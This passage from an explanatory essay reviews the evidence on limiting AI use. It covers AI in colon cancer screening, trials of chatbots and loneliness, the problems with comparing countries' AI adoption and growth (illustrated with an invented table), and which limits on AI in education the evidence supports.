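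Randomized trials show that AI helps doctors find more growths in the colon. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a review, notes that many of the extra growths are tiny, and nobody yet knows whether finding them prevents deaths. The review includes an estimate that removals of one usually harmless type of growth rose 39%, which adds cost and worry without preventing cancer. A hospital that waited for evidence on cancer deaths before using AI would lose an uncertain benefit.

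### Loneliness

Studies of chatbots and loneliness reach different results depending on how long they last and what they compare. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, by De Freitas and colleagues, found that talking with a companion chatbot made people feel less lonely, by about as much as talking with another person did. The study measured loneliness soon after the conversation, so the relief may not last.

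In a four-week trial, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how much time to spend, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

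That missing group is what the debate about limits needs. The trials also studied adults, while most proposed limits protect children.

### Why comparing countries misleads

Existing data on countries can't show whether those that adopt AI will grow faster than those that don't. In SunStar's *Economist warns laggards in AI face slower growth* (2026), the Philippine economist Ronilo Balbieran predicts that economies without AI "will grow more slowly" than those that have adopted it, and he may be right.

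There is no agreed way to measure AI adoption. SunStar's article cites a Philippine government institute's finding that 14.9% of the country's firms use AI tools, then puts overall adoption across industries at 3%. Depending on the figure, the Philippines could look like a moderate adopter or hardly one at all. Official access is no better as a measure, since the scientists used ChatGPT even in countries where it was blocked.

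A bigger problem is that richer countries adopt AI first. They have more office jobs that it can help with, better internet access and more money to spend. Suppose AI had no effect on any economy. In this invented example, rich countries would still look different from poor ones:

| Countries | Workers who use AI | Income per person | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rich | 40% | $60,000 | 2% |
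| Poor | 10% | $6,000 | 5% |

Comparing countries by AI use doesn't isolate AI's effect on their economies. Countries that use more AI are ten times richer and grow three percentage points a year more slowly, but poor countries can grow faster simply by copying technology that rich ones already have. Employment comparisons have the same problem, because rich countries tend to have older populations and fewer people entering the workforce.

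Comparing only countries with similar incomes helps but doesn't solve the problem. If one rich country uses more AI than another, it may also have more software companies or better schools, and those affect growth too. The best comparisons use a change made for reasons unrelated to the economy, such as Italy's privacy ruling. Countries also affect each other. If a country avoids AI and loses work to foreign companies that use it, its losses don't show how it would have done if every country had held back.

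### How the case for limits holds up

The evidence supports limiting AI that does students' exercises for them, and holding exams and regular practice without it. Randomized trials with Turkish students and with programmers found that both groups learned less when AI could do the task. It is plausible that some staff should stay trained to work without AI, but the evidence from medicine is mixed. The drop in hiring of young Americans is a reason to watch beginners' jobs closely, though no study shows that limiting AI would protect those jobs.

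The evidence weighs against a general ban on AI in education, because students with a good AI tutor, or in classes where the instructor designed the AI tools, learned at least as much as other students. It also contradicts the assumption that blocking a service stops people from using it. A ban may even produce the worst combination, in which students get answers from chatbots at home and never use a supervised AI tutor in class.

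The claim that a whole society would do better by waiting remains untested. The Chinese study gives two small clues, if its results hold up. The loss on entrance exams took about two years to appear, so a government that waited three years, as in the earlier example, might see this harm before its wait ended. The loss after five months of AI use also shrank, from about 25% for pupils who had used it by early 2023 to about 16% by June 2025. Strömberg and colleagues read this as a sign that students or teachers were adapting, and societies that adopted AI later could use that experience.
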